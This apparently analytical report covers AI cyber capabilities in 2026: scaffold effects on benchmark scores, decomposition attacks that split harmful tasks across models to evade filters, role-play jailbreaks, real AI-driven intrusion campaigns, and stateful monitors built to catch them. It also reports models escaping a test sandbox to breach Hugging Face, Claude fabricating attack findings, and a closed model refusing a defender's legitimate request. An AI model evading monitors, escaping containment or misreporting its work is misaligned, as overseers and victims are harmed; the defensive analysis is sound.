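However, retries help only if the agent detects its failures. An agent that detects and retries only half of its failed steps finishes 28% of the time with two tries, instead of 66%. A scaffold's ability to check for failures therefore matters as much as its ability to retry. The formula also assumes that tries are independent, so it overstates the gain for a model that repeats its mistakes.

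AISI in Britain tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. The open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with the closed Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't say whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. A better scaffold might fix the second problem but not the first. The stronger closed model GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of its ten runs, according to Digital Today.

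### The same weights, scoring 0.61 and 8.34

Japan's AI Safety Institute discovered by accident how much a model's score can depend on the scaffold. In October 2026 it reported on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. The institute tested the model on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model writes attack code, and a program runs the code and awards up to 16 points for what the code achieves. The institute allowed one attempt per flaw and up to 300 exchanges between the model and the scaffold.

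GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points in an evaluation by IPA's AI safety institute, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute had expected GLM-5.3 to score higher, so it checked the logs and found that the model had sent nothing to the scoring program on 32 of the 41 tasks.

The institute then changed three settings in the scaffold, which mainly affected whether the model had access to its own earlier reasoning, and ran both GLM models again. This time GLM-5.3 submitted code on every task and averaged 8.34 points. On eight tasks it reached the most serious of the five levels of attack, which GLM-5.2 never did. The institute couldn't tell which of the three changes had caused the improvement.

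The first scaffold had hidden nearly all of GLM-5.3's ability, and a tester who stopped there would have called the model harmless. But the same changes to the scaffold raised GLM-5.2 only from 2.80 to 3.37. Repairing a scaffold just lets a model use the ability it already has, and most of the difference between the two GLM models came from their training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, letting it practise in controlled environments.

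The institute also had to revise its October 2 conclusion, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced attack-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3 had been out for about a month when the institute reported this.

### Three testers on one benchmark

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, used the same benchmark for both models, and Z.ai published its own score for GLM-5.3. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a simple scaffold that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with a limit of 300 messages per task. The table gives all scores as percentages of the maximum. They come from the Japanese article, except for CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8.

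| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese institute, first settings | 17.5 | 3.8 | 32.6 |
| Japanese institute, revised settings | 21.0 | 52.1 | not run again |
| CAISI | 21.4 | about 61 | 38.1 |
| Z.ai | | about 54 | |

After the Japanese institute repaired its scaffold, the testers' results were close. CAISI's higher figure for GLM-5.3 counts the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made one. The agreement is reassuring because the testers have different interests. Z.ai wants its model to look capable. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, and its report compares Chinese models with American ones. The Japanese institute has no obvious stake in either country's developers.

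The comparison between GLM-5.3 and Opus 4.8 is less reliable because the Japanese institute didn't rerun Opus with the revised settings. Both government testers still put GLM-5.3 well ahead, and it was also cheap to run. The Japanese institute estimated that all 41 tasks cost $679, or about $17 each.

CAISI ran the closed models with their providers' filters switched off to measure the most they could do, though their trained refusals were still in place. An ordinary customer would find it harder to reach 38.1% with Opus 4.8, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can reach its 21.4%. Comparing the models' abilities therefore understates how attractive the open-weight model is to an attacker.

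GLM-5.2 did relatively better on CAISI's 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, solving 39.3% of them, against 48.4% for Opus 4.8 and 70.5% for GPT-5.5. CAISI set a budget of one million tokens per challenge, with input tokens weighted less than output tokens. AISI's short security tasks allowed 2.5 million tokens and five attempts, so the two institutes' scores can't be compared directly, even for the same model.

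In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Barry estimated that the same model was six to seven months behind, based on a different set of tests.

### Attacks with several stages

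ExploitBench tests whether a model can write code that exploits a given flaw. An intruder in a real network also has to decide where to go next and recover when a route is closed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, has 13 scenarios of this kind, drawn from real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model.

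In those three scenarios, the agent moved from one machine to others, built alternative routes and repaired its own scripts when they failed. Such error correction makes an agent more likely to finish a long chain of steps. Irregular had first seen similar behaviour in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

Counting a scenario as completed if the model succeeds at least once is generous, because a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This may be the right measure for an attacker who can keep retrying, but it is a poor measure of reliability. GLM-5.3 was also far from the best model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate and slightly different assessment, according to AsiaOne. Irregular is a commercial AI security firm, so it benefits if companies take the danger seriously, though a company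 wanting to exaggerate would be unlikely to publicise ten failures out of 13.

Anthropic found a smaller gap in its tests, where GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on a software flaw in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos because of these abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models.

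Anthropic has a stronger interest in the results than the other testers. It competes with Z.ai, and finding that a rival released a model with similar abilities and no serious safeguards supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos. A company that chooses which attacks to try also has some influence over how its own model compares. But Irregular and the Japanese institute reached similar conclusions about what GLM-5.3 can do, so the overall finding doesn't depend on Anthropic. Anthropic also acknowledges that defenders can use GLM-5.3, as they have used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

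Axios reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and gave access only to selected security partners during that time. The delay gave defenders a small head start.

### A weak supervisor with strong workers

Each agent described so far ran on a single model. A scaffold can also use an open-weight model as a supervisor that delegates the work to a closed model. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* to test a monitor that looks for misuse across many accounts.

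The supervisor, gpt-oss-120b, received the whole task and assigned narrow parts of it to separate copies of GPT-5.2, none of which was given the overall aim. The scaffold stored their results for the supervisor to combine, and a checking program periodically tested whether the task was solved. The tasks were ten hard exercises from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The table shows the share that each arrangement solved.

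| Arrangement | Solved, in percent |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b alone | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b directing 3 GPT-5.2 workers | 23.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b directing 10 GPT-5.2 workers | 36.7 to 40.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b directing 20 GPT-5.2 workers | 20.0 |
| GLM-5 alone | 90.0 |
| GLM-5 directing 10 GPT-5.2 workers | 90.0 to 100.0 |

The lower figure in each range comes from runs in which the supervisor hid the purpose of the work from GPT-5.2. Hiding it lowered the success rate by at most one task in ten, a difference that could be due to chance with so few tasks.

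By itself, gpt-oss couldn't solve any of the exercises, but it could direct a team of closed models that solved almost four in ten. This extends the work of Jones and colleagues from single answers to agents that act over many steps. The lower half of the table makes the result much less worrying, because GLM-5, another open-weight model, solved nine in ten without GPT-5.2. An attacker who could download GLM-5 had no reason to use gpt-oss to direct closed models, at least for these ten exercises.

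A second experiment kept everything in one conversation and used 12 exercises, each attempted three times. Here Brown and colleagues also measured GPT-5.2 working directly:

| Arrangement | Solved |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b alone | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 0.444 |
| gpt-oss-120b passes the whole task to GPT-5.2 | 0.417 |
| gpt-oss-120b splits the task by a fixed plan | 0.278 |
| gpt-oss-120b adapts its requests turn by turn | 0.639 |

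In the last row, a weak model and a strong one did better together than the strong one did alone.

### Models, structure or extra attempts

Brown and colleagues conclude that the gain in the second experiment comes from how the supervisor divides the task, not just from the quality of the worker. Their controls partly support this. Passing the whole task to a second model produced about the same score as using GPT-5.2 alone, and splitting the task according to a fixed plan made the result worse. The advantage appeared only when the supervisor could read each answer before deciding what to ask next.

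However, luck could explain the difference from GPT-5.2 alone. The two scores amount to 23 and 16 successes in 36 runs each, a difference of 19 points with a standard error of about 12 even if all the runs are independent. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the 36-point difference between adapting and following a fixed plan.

Extra attempts are another possible explanation. Each new turn gives GPT-5.2 a fresh chance to find the answer. If GPT-5.2 had simply tried every exercise twice, and the tries were independent, it would have solved

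$$1 - (1 - 0.444)^2 = 0.69$$

or slightly more than the adaptive pair. This is the most that a second try could be expected to add, because a model that fails an exercise once is likely to fail it again. The true figure is somewhere between 0.444 and 0.69, which is too wide a range to settle the question. Some of GPT-5.2's failures may also have been refusals, in which case part of the gain came from getting round its safeguards.

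A control in which GPT-5.2 directed itself for the same number of turns would distinguish between these explanations. Jones and colleagues included a control of this kind in 2024.

The first experiment gives a little more evidence that extra attempts weren't all that mattered. A team of 20 workers solved only about half as many exercises as a team of ten, so structure can evidently hurt performance as well as improve it. Perhaps a weak supervisor can't keep track of 20 sets of results.

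It is also doubtful whether the team in the first experiment outperformed GPT-5.2. The ten exercises in that experiment seem to be ten of the 12 in the second. If so, GPT-5.2's 16 successes on the 12 imply a score of 33% to 53% on the ten, depending on how it did on the other two. The team scored 36.7% to 40.0%, which is within that range. In that case, the gpt-oss supervisor added no clear ability to GPT-5.2, but it offered an attacker a way to use GPT-5.2 without showing it the whole task.

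The model makes the biggest difference in both sets of evidence. Without any workers, replacing gpt-oss with GLM-5 raised the score on the ten exercises from 0% to 90%. Replacing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 in the same scaffold more than doubled the Japanese institute's score. The scaffold determines how much of its ability a model can use on a task, and a poor one can waste nearly all of that ability. There is much less evidence that an open-weight model performs far better in an elaborate scaffold than in a simple one that works.

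### When there are few refusals to remove

An attacker can remove the refusals from any of these models, but the models often refused little or nothing in hacking tests to begin with. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios, and GLM-5.2 refused none of ten CAISI tasks that involved developing attack code. In 2025, gpt-oss didn't refuse OpenAI's security exercises either. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI, which got past the refusals by asking again.

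CAISI also sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 single requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. So its refusals depend much more on stated bad intent than on the task itself. This is understandable, since a company testing its own software needs the same attack code as a criminal, but it protects only against people who reveal their bad intent.

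Removing the refusals would therefore add almost nothing to GLM-5.2's score on attack code. It would mainly save the attacker from having to word requests carefully, and make an agent more reliable on long runs, which a single refusal could stop. With GLM-5.3, the effort saved might be even smaller. If a simple technique works 64% of the time, the bottom of Anthropic's range, at least one of two independent tries will work 87% of the time.

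Refusal training can still be useful in other fields, such as biology. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models did, though more than the American ones. Removing refusals could have a larger effect in biology than in cyber, as it did when OpenAI tested gpt-oss on biological threats. CAISI didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 without refusals in either field, and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

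For hacking, an attacker no longer needs to combine an open-weight model's compliance with a closed model's skill, as in the experiments of 2024, because GLM-5.3 has a good deal of both. A closed model is worth adding only where it is clearly better, for example on long attacks, where GPT-6 Astra did far better than GLM-5.3. The closed model's provider also sees the most activity on those tasks.

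### What a simulated network leaves out

AISI's simulated networks have no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alert. This particularly favours persistent agents, whose advantage would shrink on a well-monitored network. In the ten-step example, two tries per step gave the agent a 66% chance of finishing. If every failed try had a 50% chance of alerting someone who then shut the attacker out, the chance of finishing would fall to 28%. Allowing a third try would add little, because most of the runs that needed one would already have ended.

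The exploit tests were also simplified because the Japanese institute ran V8 by itself, without the rest of the browser. A real browser confines V8 to a protected area, so an attacker who takes control of V8 still has to break out of that area to reach the rest of the computer. An attack that earned all 16 points might therefore do very little to a Chrome user.

Testers also give the agent information that a real intruder may not have. In ExploitBench, they tell the agent that a flaw exists and give it the patch that fixes it. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a program confirms the right answer. A real intruder may spend days on a system that has no usable flaw, without any sign that the search is hopeless.

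The flaws in ExploitBench were also public, so the models may have read about them in training. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. According to Pogorelec, it sometimes gave the model an early clue and at other times only supported what the model had already found. Remembering a program's original code makes a planted change much easier to spot, but doesn't help to find a flaw that was always there. Irregular found that closed models also relied on memorised code, so this doesn't explain the gap between open and closed models.

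Other differences make the tests understate what attackers can do. A human can step in when an agent stalls at step 11, and AISI says it didn't tune its setup to get the most out of open-weight models. The Japanese institute warns that a test may fail to reveal an ability that a model has, as happened in its own first run of GLM-5.3. Many real networks are also unmonitored, and an attacker who doesn't care which victim to hit can look for those. At AISI's estimate of $46 for a full run with GLM-5.2, trying a hundred such networks would cost less than $5,000.

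Many organisations take weeks or months to install a fix for a known flaw, so an agent that can exploit only published flaws can still attack those organisations in the meantime. The Japanese institute therefore suggests that security teams use results like these, along with the usual severity ratings and lists of flaws already under attack, to decide what to fix first. It hasn't yet tested whether this improves their decisions.

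## What reported attacks show about mixing models

Attackers have used AI agents against real companies and governments since at least 2025, and some of them had more than one model. It is much harder to establish whether the second model made a difference. Jones and colleagues could run each of their models alone for comparison, but someone investigating a real break-in has only the logs, accounts and control panels that the attacker failed to hide. To show that the combination mattered, the investigator would need evidence of which model did which part, and some reason to think that neither could have done the whole job.

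### A divided attack on a single model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

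The attackers had built their own scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software for programmers. An operator entered a target, and the scaffold gave separate Claude agents narrow jobs such as scanning a system or checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The scaffold kept track of the attack, collected the results and used them to write the next requests. The agents did most of the technical work by running ordinary open-source security programs.

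People approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes, mostly reading Claude's findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed and pattern of the requests.

This attack used decomposition against real victims, but as far as anyone knows, all the pieces went to the same closed model. Claude seems to have done some of the splitting itself, since Anthropic describes it as both directing the attack and carrying out the parts. A model that would refuse the whole task should also have refused to direct it, but the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude's cooperation, so the operation relied on a jailbreak as well as decomposition, and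 we can't tell how well either would have worked alone.

The group may also have used an open-weight model, though there is no evidence that it did. Anthropic points out that it can see only how people use Claude. If the operators had asked an uncensored model to plan the campaign, or to write something that Claude declined to write, Anthropic's records wouldn't include it.

Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. Their reliance on one provider was also a weakness. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. If the group had already set up an open-weight model, it could have carried on, though perhaps less effectively.

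### DeepSeek and Claude Code in a hundred break-ins

A criminal campaign from autumn 2026 looks more like a real mixture. In *Inside Cairn* (2026), Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge describes more than 20 control panels that attackers had apparently left open on the internet. He searched for them after another company, Gambit Security, recovered a criminal's server and found several scaffolds on it.

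The panels belonged to Cairn, an open-source scaffold that takes a starting point and a goal. Its agents post each fact they discover to a shared board, where a person can also post hints. The agents decide what to try next and continue until they reach the goal or have nothing left to try. Cairn's author says it wasn't designed for hacking.

The busiest attacker was a Chinese speaker with 14 panels. According to *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal, the attacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, mostly online shops, and succeeded at more than 100 companies. The instructions were under 100 Chinese characters long, and a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the whole campaign cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 per success and $4 per attempt.

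The evidence for the break-ins is unusually good. Reuters identified the victims from the attacker's panels, and SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged that the attacker had got in. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken remedial action and had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the attacker took in total.

The evidence about which models the attackers used is weaker. Fagerland told Reuters that the campaign appeared to use a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code. But Claude Code is a scaffold that people can connect to other companies' models, so its name in a log doesn't prove that the attackers used Claude. Claims Journal also mentions Russian-speaking extortionists who broke into seven organisations with Cursor, an AI coding tool, but the tool's name likewise doesn't show which model they used.

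If Claude did take part, it may have handled the difficult steps while DeepSeek did the routine ones. It is equally possible that the attacker used DeepSeek for some sites and Claude for others, or changed models partway through for some practical reason. Two agents on the same project may also have run on different models. Cairn's shared board would then have automatically shown each agent what the other had found, so the models' work would have been combined without anyone planning it.

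One way to test whether combining the models mattered would be to compare the attacker's success rate on sites tried with DeepSeek alone with the rate on sites tried with both models. About one attempt in twelve succeeded overall. A similar rate in both groups would suggest that the second model added little, unless the attacker saved it for the hardest targets.

### An espionage group with two models

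Ten days after NorForge's report, the security company CrowdStrike published *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). It reports that a China-linked group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used the agent scaffold ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial language model in the campaign. ARTEX is open-source software for testing a network's security with several agents at once.

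Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations. A single control server attacked targets in at least 14 countries over 11 days in October. CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a probable one at a third, and a break-in at an interior ministry in the Middle East. Another part of the campaign targeted 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy.

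CrowdStrike had better evidence than most investigators because the server intermittently exposed the attackers' files and their agents' transcripts. Transcripts can show what each model received and where its answer went. The presence of two models alone shows only that the group had access to both, not whether one directed the other or was a spare.

Bot Mutiny notes that no government or victim has publicly confirmed the findings, so the outcome is less certain than in the Cairn case. CrowdStrike also sells protection against attacks like these, which is a reason to want confirmation, but it doesn't suggest that the company invented the transcripts.

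### Refusals, cost and spare models

Replacing one model with another gives an attacker a different advantage from splitting a job between models. The clearest example of replacement comes from Talos, Cisco's security research group. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses logs of attackers' prompts that AI tools had left on the attackers' own machines. After a model refused one attacker's request, the attacker switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

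The refusal barely hindered that attacker, who did the work with the uncensored model alone. This is ordinary misuse of one open model. It would count as decomposition only if the attacker had gone back to the model that refused for the harmless parts of the task.

Most of the attackers in the logs didn't need to do either, because the model usually complied when they told it they had permission. In another case, a model objected to someone who ran attacks that flood websites with traffic, but only after it had built the tools. Biasini saw the same weakness across models and platforms.

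If a sentence of reassurance is enough to get a model to help, dividing the task among several models is wasted effort. This fits the results of Brown and colleagues' biology tests. A shortage of mixed-model attacks in 2026 wouldn't be good evidence that the method fails, because attackers may have had easier options.

Cost is another reason to use several models. In a separate report on October 21, CrowdStrike described four groups running agent campaigns, two with elaborate scaffolds and two with simple ones. Geller (2026) reports in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* that the groups with simple scaffolds still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main limit on a campaign's size is the token budget rather than engineering difficulty.

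An attacker on a tight budget might well use a cheap model for scanning and an expensive one only for the steps the cheap one can't do. The attacker would then be dividing the work by price, perhaps without considering which requests each model refuses. The expensive model could then receive openly harmful requests, which its provider would be more likely to notice than the harmless fragments in the experiments.

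Cost can also lead an attacker to drop the closed model. In Forlini (2026), *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that attackers can use open models that are similarly capable and cheaper, though possibly harder to set up. Ji doesn't estimate how many attackers do this. Recent open-weight models score high in hacking tests, which makes the option plausible.

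A second model can also serve as a backup, letting attackers continue if a provider closes their account in the middle of a campaign. A list of the software found on a server doesn't show whether a model was a backup or was used together with another.

The order of requests helps show why an attacker used more than one model. If one model's output appears in a request to another, the attacker or a scaffold was combining them. If the second model receives the same request that the first just refused, the attacker probably switched because of the refusal. Switching models between targets, with no refusal beforehand, suggests that the reason was cost or availability. These signs aren't conclusive, since an attacker can have several motives at once.

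Even clear proof that an attacker combined models wouldn't show that combining them made the attack succeed. Biasini found that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they could do with AI. Beginners got limited tools that they struggled to improve, while experts got sophisticated ones. Experts are presumably also better at setting up two models, so experts using two models would succeed more often than beginners using one, even if the second model contributed nothing.

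### Which attackers get caught

A provider's cases come from its own customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance and scams. Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable and novel examples and says they aren't typical misuse, so they can't show how common any method is, including mixing models.

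The attackers in those cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the cases involved the more capable Fable or Mythos-class models. This could mean that the safeguards on the stronger models worked, or that the attackers couldn't get access to those models or didn't want to pay for them. It could also mean that Anthropic missed some misuse.

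Mixing models makes it likelier that a provider will miss something. Suppose there are 100 attackers. Forty use only a closed model, 40 combine it with an open-weight model, and 20 run an open-weight model on their own machines and nothing else. The provider catches half of the first group. The second group sends it only innocent-looking fragments, so it catches a tenth of them. These numbers are invented, but they show how the distortion works:

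| Group | Attackers | Caught by the provider | Share of caught cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model only | 40 | 20 | 83% |
| Both models | 40 | 4 | 17% |
| Open-weight model only | 20 | 0 | 0% |

Attackers who mix models make up 40% of all attackers but only four (17%) of the provider's cases. The provider may not recognise those four as mixed, because it has no record of what the other model did. A reader of its report could easily conclude that nobody mixes models.

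Exposed control panels have a different bias. They can reveal every model in a scaffold, but only for attackers who left the panel open. Snorre Fagerland found that most of the AI control panels he came across required a login. All the malicious activity on the open Cairn panels seemed financially motivated, and he supposed that state-sponsored groups know how to secure theirs. However, Vapor Panda's exposed server shows that an espionage group can be careless too.

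Talos's logs are skewed towards closed models because they came from programs such as Claude Code and Gemini, which normally send requests to a company's servers. An attacker who runs a model on their own machine may also leave logs, but no provider has a copy, so investigators would need to obtain the machine. Public reports therefore probably understate the use of local open-weight models, by an unknown amount.

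A report that names DeepSeek doesn't establish that the attackers ran the model locally, because people can either download DeepSeek's open weights or buy access to its models by the token. Fagerland estimated the Cairn attacker's spending in tokens, and CrowdStrike's phrase "another commercial LLM" suggests that it regarded DeepSeek as a commercial service too. If the attackers did buy access, these weren't cases of local use.

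### Hugging Face turns to GLM-5.2

Defenders also switch models. In July 2026 an autonomous agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for download. Biasini explains that the intruders were models in an authorised evaluation, with their safeguards deliberately relaxed. They escaped from their isolated test environment, found several real vulnerabilities and combined them to break into Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI and Hugging Face each published an account of the incident.

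Hugging Face first asked a closed model to help with its defence, but the model refused. The company then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and used it to help fend off the attack, Forlini reports. The attacker in Talos's logs also switched from a model that refused to an uncensored one. In both cases one model replaced the other, with no sign that the two divided the work.

Such a refusal could happen because someone investigating an intrusion may need to show a model the attacker's commands and ask what they do or what the attacker could try next. That request looks much like one from the attacker, and the investigator is also under time pressure.

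*Sorry, I can't help with that* (Bianco, 2026) argues that defenders risk losing their advantage if they can't adjust the safeguards on the models they use. Open-weight models give them that control. A closed provider could offer something similar by giving verified security teams a less restricted model, but a team would need that access before an attack began and would have to trust the provider not to refuse at the wrong moment.

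In the argument over open weights, Forlini contrasts the case with the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that open models create a risk of widespread and possibly devastating cyberattacks. The case is good evidence that a refusal can hurt a defender and that an open-weight model can be a useful fallback, but it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Hugging Face works with open-weight models every day and could switch to one during an emergency, which a hospital or a small shop would probably find much harder. The shops on the Cairn attacker's list faced agents that cost about $4 per target.

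## What providers can detect across many harmless-looking requests

Anthropic reconstructed the 2025 espionage campaign by combining evidence from many separate Claude sessions. Most safety filters can't do this, because they check one conversation at a time. To catch people who split a harmful task across requests, a provider has to keep records of many requests and be able to tell which ones belong together.

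### Why one request isn't enough

Suppose two people send a chatbot the same request for a sample hospital accountant's CV. One is looking for work and the other is preparing three hundred fraudulent applications. Any filter that checks only the text has to treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them, because they differ in what they do with the answer.

In a 2025 benchmark paper, Brown and colleagues tested Llama Guard, an open-weight filter, on harmless-looking parts of biology questions that leading models refuse and of ones they answer. The score was the probability that the filter would rate a part of a refused question as more suspicious than a part of an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.60, compared with 0.71 for jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of these requests raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89, respectively. A perfect score may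 be impossible because some parts of refused questions are ordinary biology.

If a provider blocked every request that might be part of a harmful task, nearly all of the people affected would be honest. Filters for requests that look sensitive already inconvenience some honest users. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports Anthropic's figure that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which cover hacking, biology and chemistry, divert under 5% of sessions to an older model. Blocking sample CVs and ordinary programming help as well would affect far more people.

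### Ten thousand alerts for ninety attackers

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Imagine a service with a million accounts, 100 of which belong to people dividing up a harmful task. A monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts. It raises 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. The share of alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{br}{br + (1-b)f}$$

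where $b$ is the share of accounts that belong to attackers, $r$ the share of attackers caught and $f$ the share of honest accounts flagged. Here it comes to 0.9%. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would shut out 111 honest customers for each attacker. If staff spent ten minutes on each alert instead, they would need about 1,700 hours.

A second, closer check can greatly improve this. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real attackers and clears 99% of the honest accounts. That leaves 81 attackers and about 100 honest users, so almost half of the remaining alerts are correct. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but an honest user with an unusual job might well look suspicious to both.

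### Remembering one account's most suspicious requests

The simplest way to consider requests together is to follow each account over time, a basic form of stateful monitoring. Brown and colleagues tested a version that saves an account's most suspicious requests, up to 30 out of as many as 400. With each new request, a language model reviews the saved ones and judges the user rather than the single request.

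With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller Llama Guard it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so spotting a pattern seems to take a fairly capable model. Even a monitor that scores above 0.86 can produce mostly false alerts. The hypothetical monitor above, with its 90% catch rate and 1% false alarm rate, would score at least 0.89, but it produced over a hundred false alerts for each correct one. In harder test conditions, false alarms rose considerably with every classifier tested.

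### Grouping requests from different accounts

Following one account doesn't help if the attacker uses several. In May 2026, Brown and colleagues published a monitor that compares conversations from different accounts as they happen. It works in four steps:

1. **Score.** A language model gives each new request a suspicion score from 0 to 1, taking the conversation so far into account.
2. **Group.** Software turns the conversation into a list of numbers, with similar conversations getting similar lists. It adds the conversation to the group with the closest average, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
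3. **Accumulate.** Each group keeps its most suspicious conversations, leaves out duplicates and adds up the highest scores.
4. **Escalate.** If the total passes a limit, or the new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model examines the related conversations together and decides whether to allow the request.

Suppose a provider refuses any single request that scores above 0.8, and examines a group of requests when its five highest scores add up to more than 1.5. The provider would allow each of five requests that score 0.35, but their scores add up to 1.75, so it would examine the group.

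The monitor compares each new request with the average of each group of stored conversations, because regrouping all the conversations every time would take too long. With 100,000 conversations, regrouping could take about ten billion comparisons, whereas checking a request against 1,000 group averages takes 1,000.

However, similar requests may come from different people. Nursing students revising for the same exam would also form a group, and the language model in the last step has to classify their requests as harmless. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* found in August 2026 that monitoring fails when a provider can't tell which requests belong together.

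### How well the online monitor worked

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks in simulated traffic made from coding-agent and web-browsing records. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The standard monitor in the table used the same language model but judged each conversation separately.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
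|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Online | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Online, strict setting | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, strict setting | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Online, loose setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, loose setting | about 85% | 9.01% |

When set to catch 85% of the attacks, the online monitor refused fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the standard one. It also caught attacks about 30% earlier. In one comparison, its slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the standard monitor. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor, because few requests reached the slower final step.

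Brown and colleagues report that the online monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly because the two traffic levels have different false-alarm rates. But a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one is probably still far too few to represent a popular service. At the strict setting, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse 14,700 of them. The standard monitor would refuse just as many, so grouping is an improvement. Still, I would use either one to choose cases for review before letting it block people automatically.

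The researchers also had six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked attack successive versions of it for two months, and used the weaknesses they found to improve it. Unexpectedly, the monitor also helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks, because people try variations of the same jailbreak in different sessions. Brown and colleagues still conclude that the monitor doesn't solve the problem, and that a determined attacker could complete part of a task unnoticed.

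### Customers who don't want records kept

A provider can't compare requests that it has deleted. Some businesses had agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their prompts or answers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that since 9 June 2026, most of these customers have had to accept 30 days of storage to use its most capable models. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A few approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation. Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

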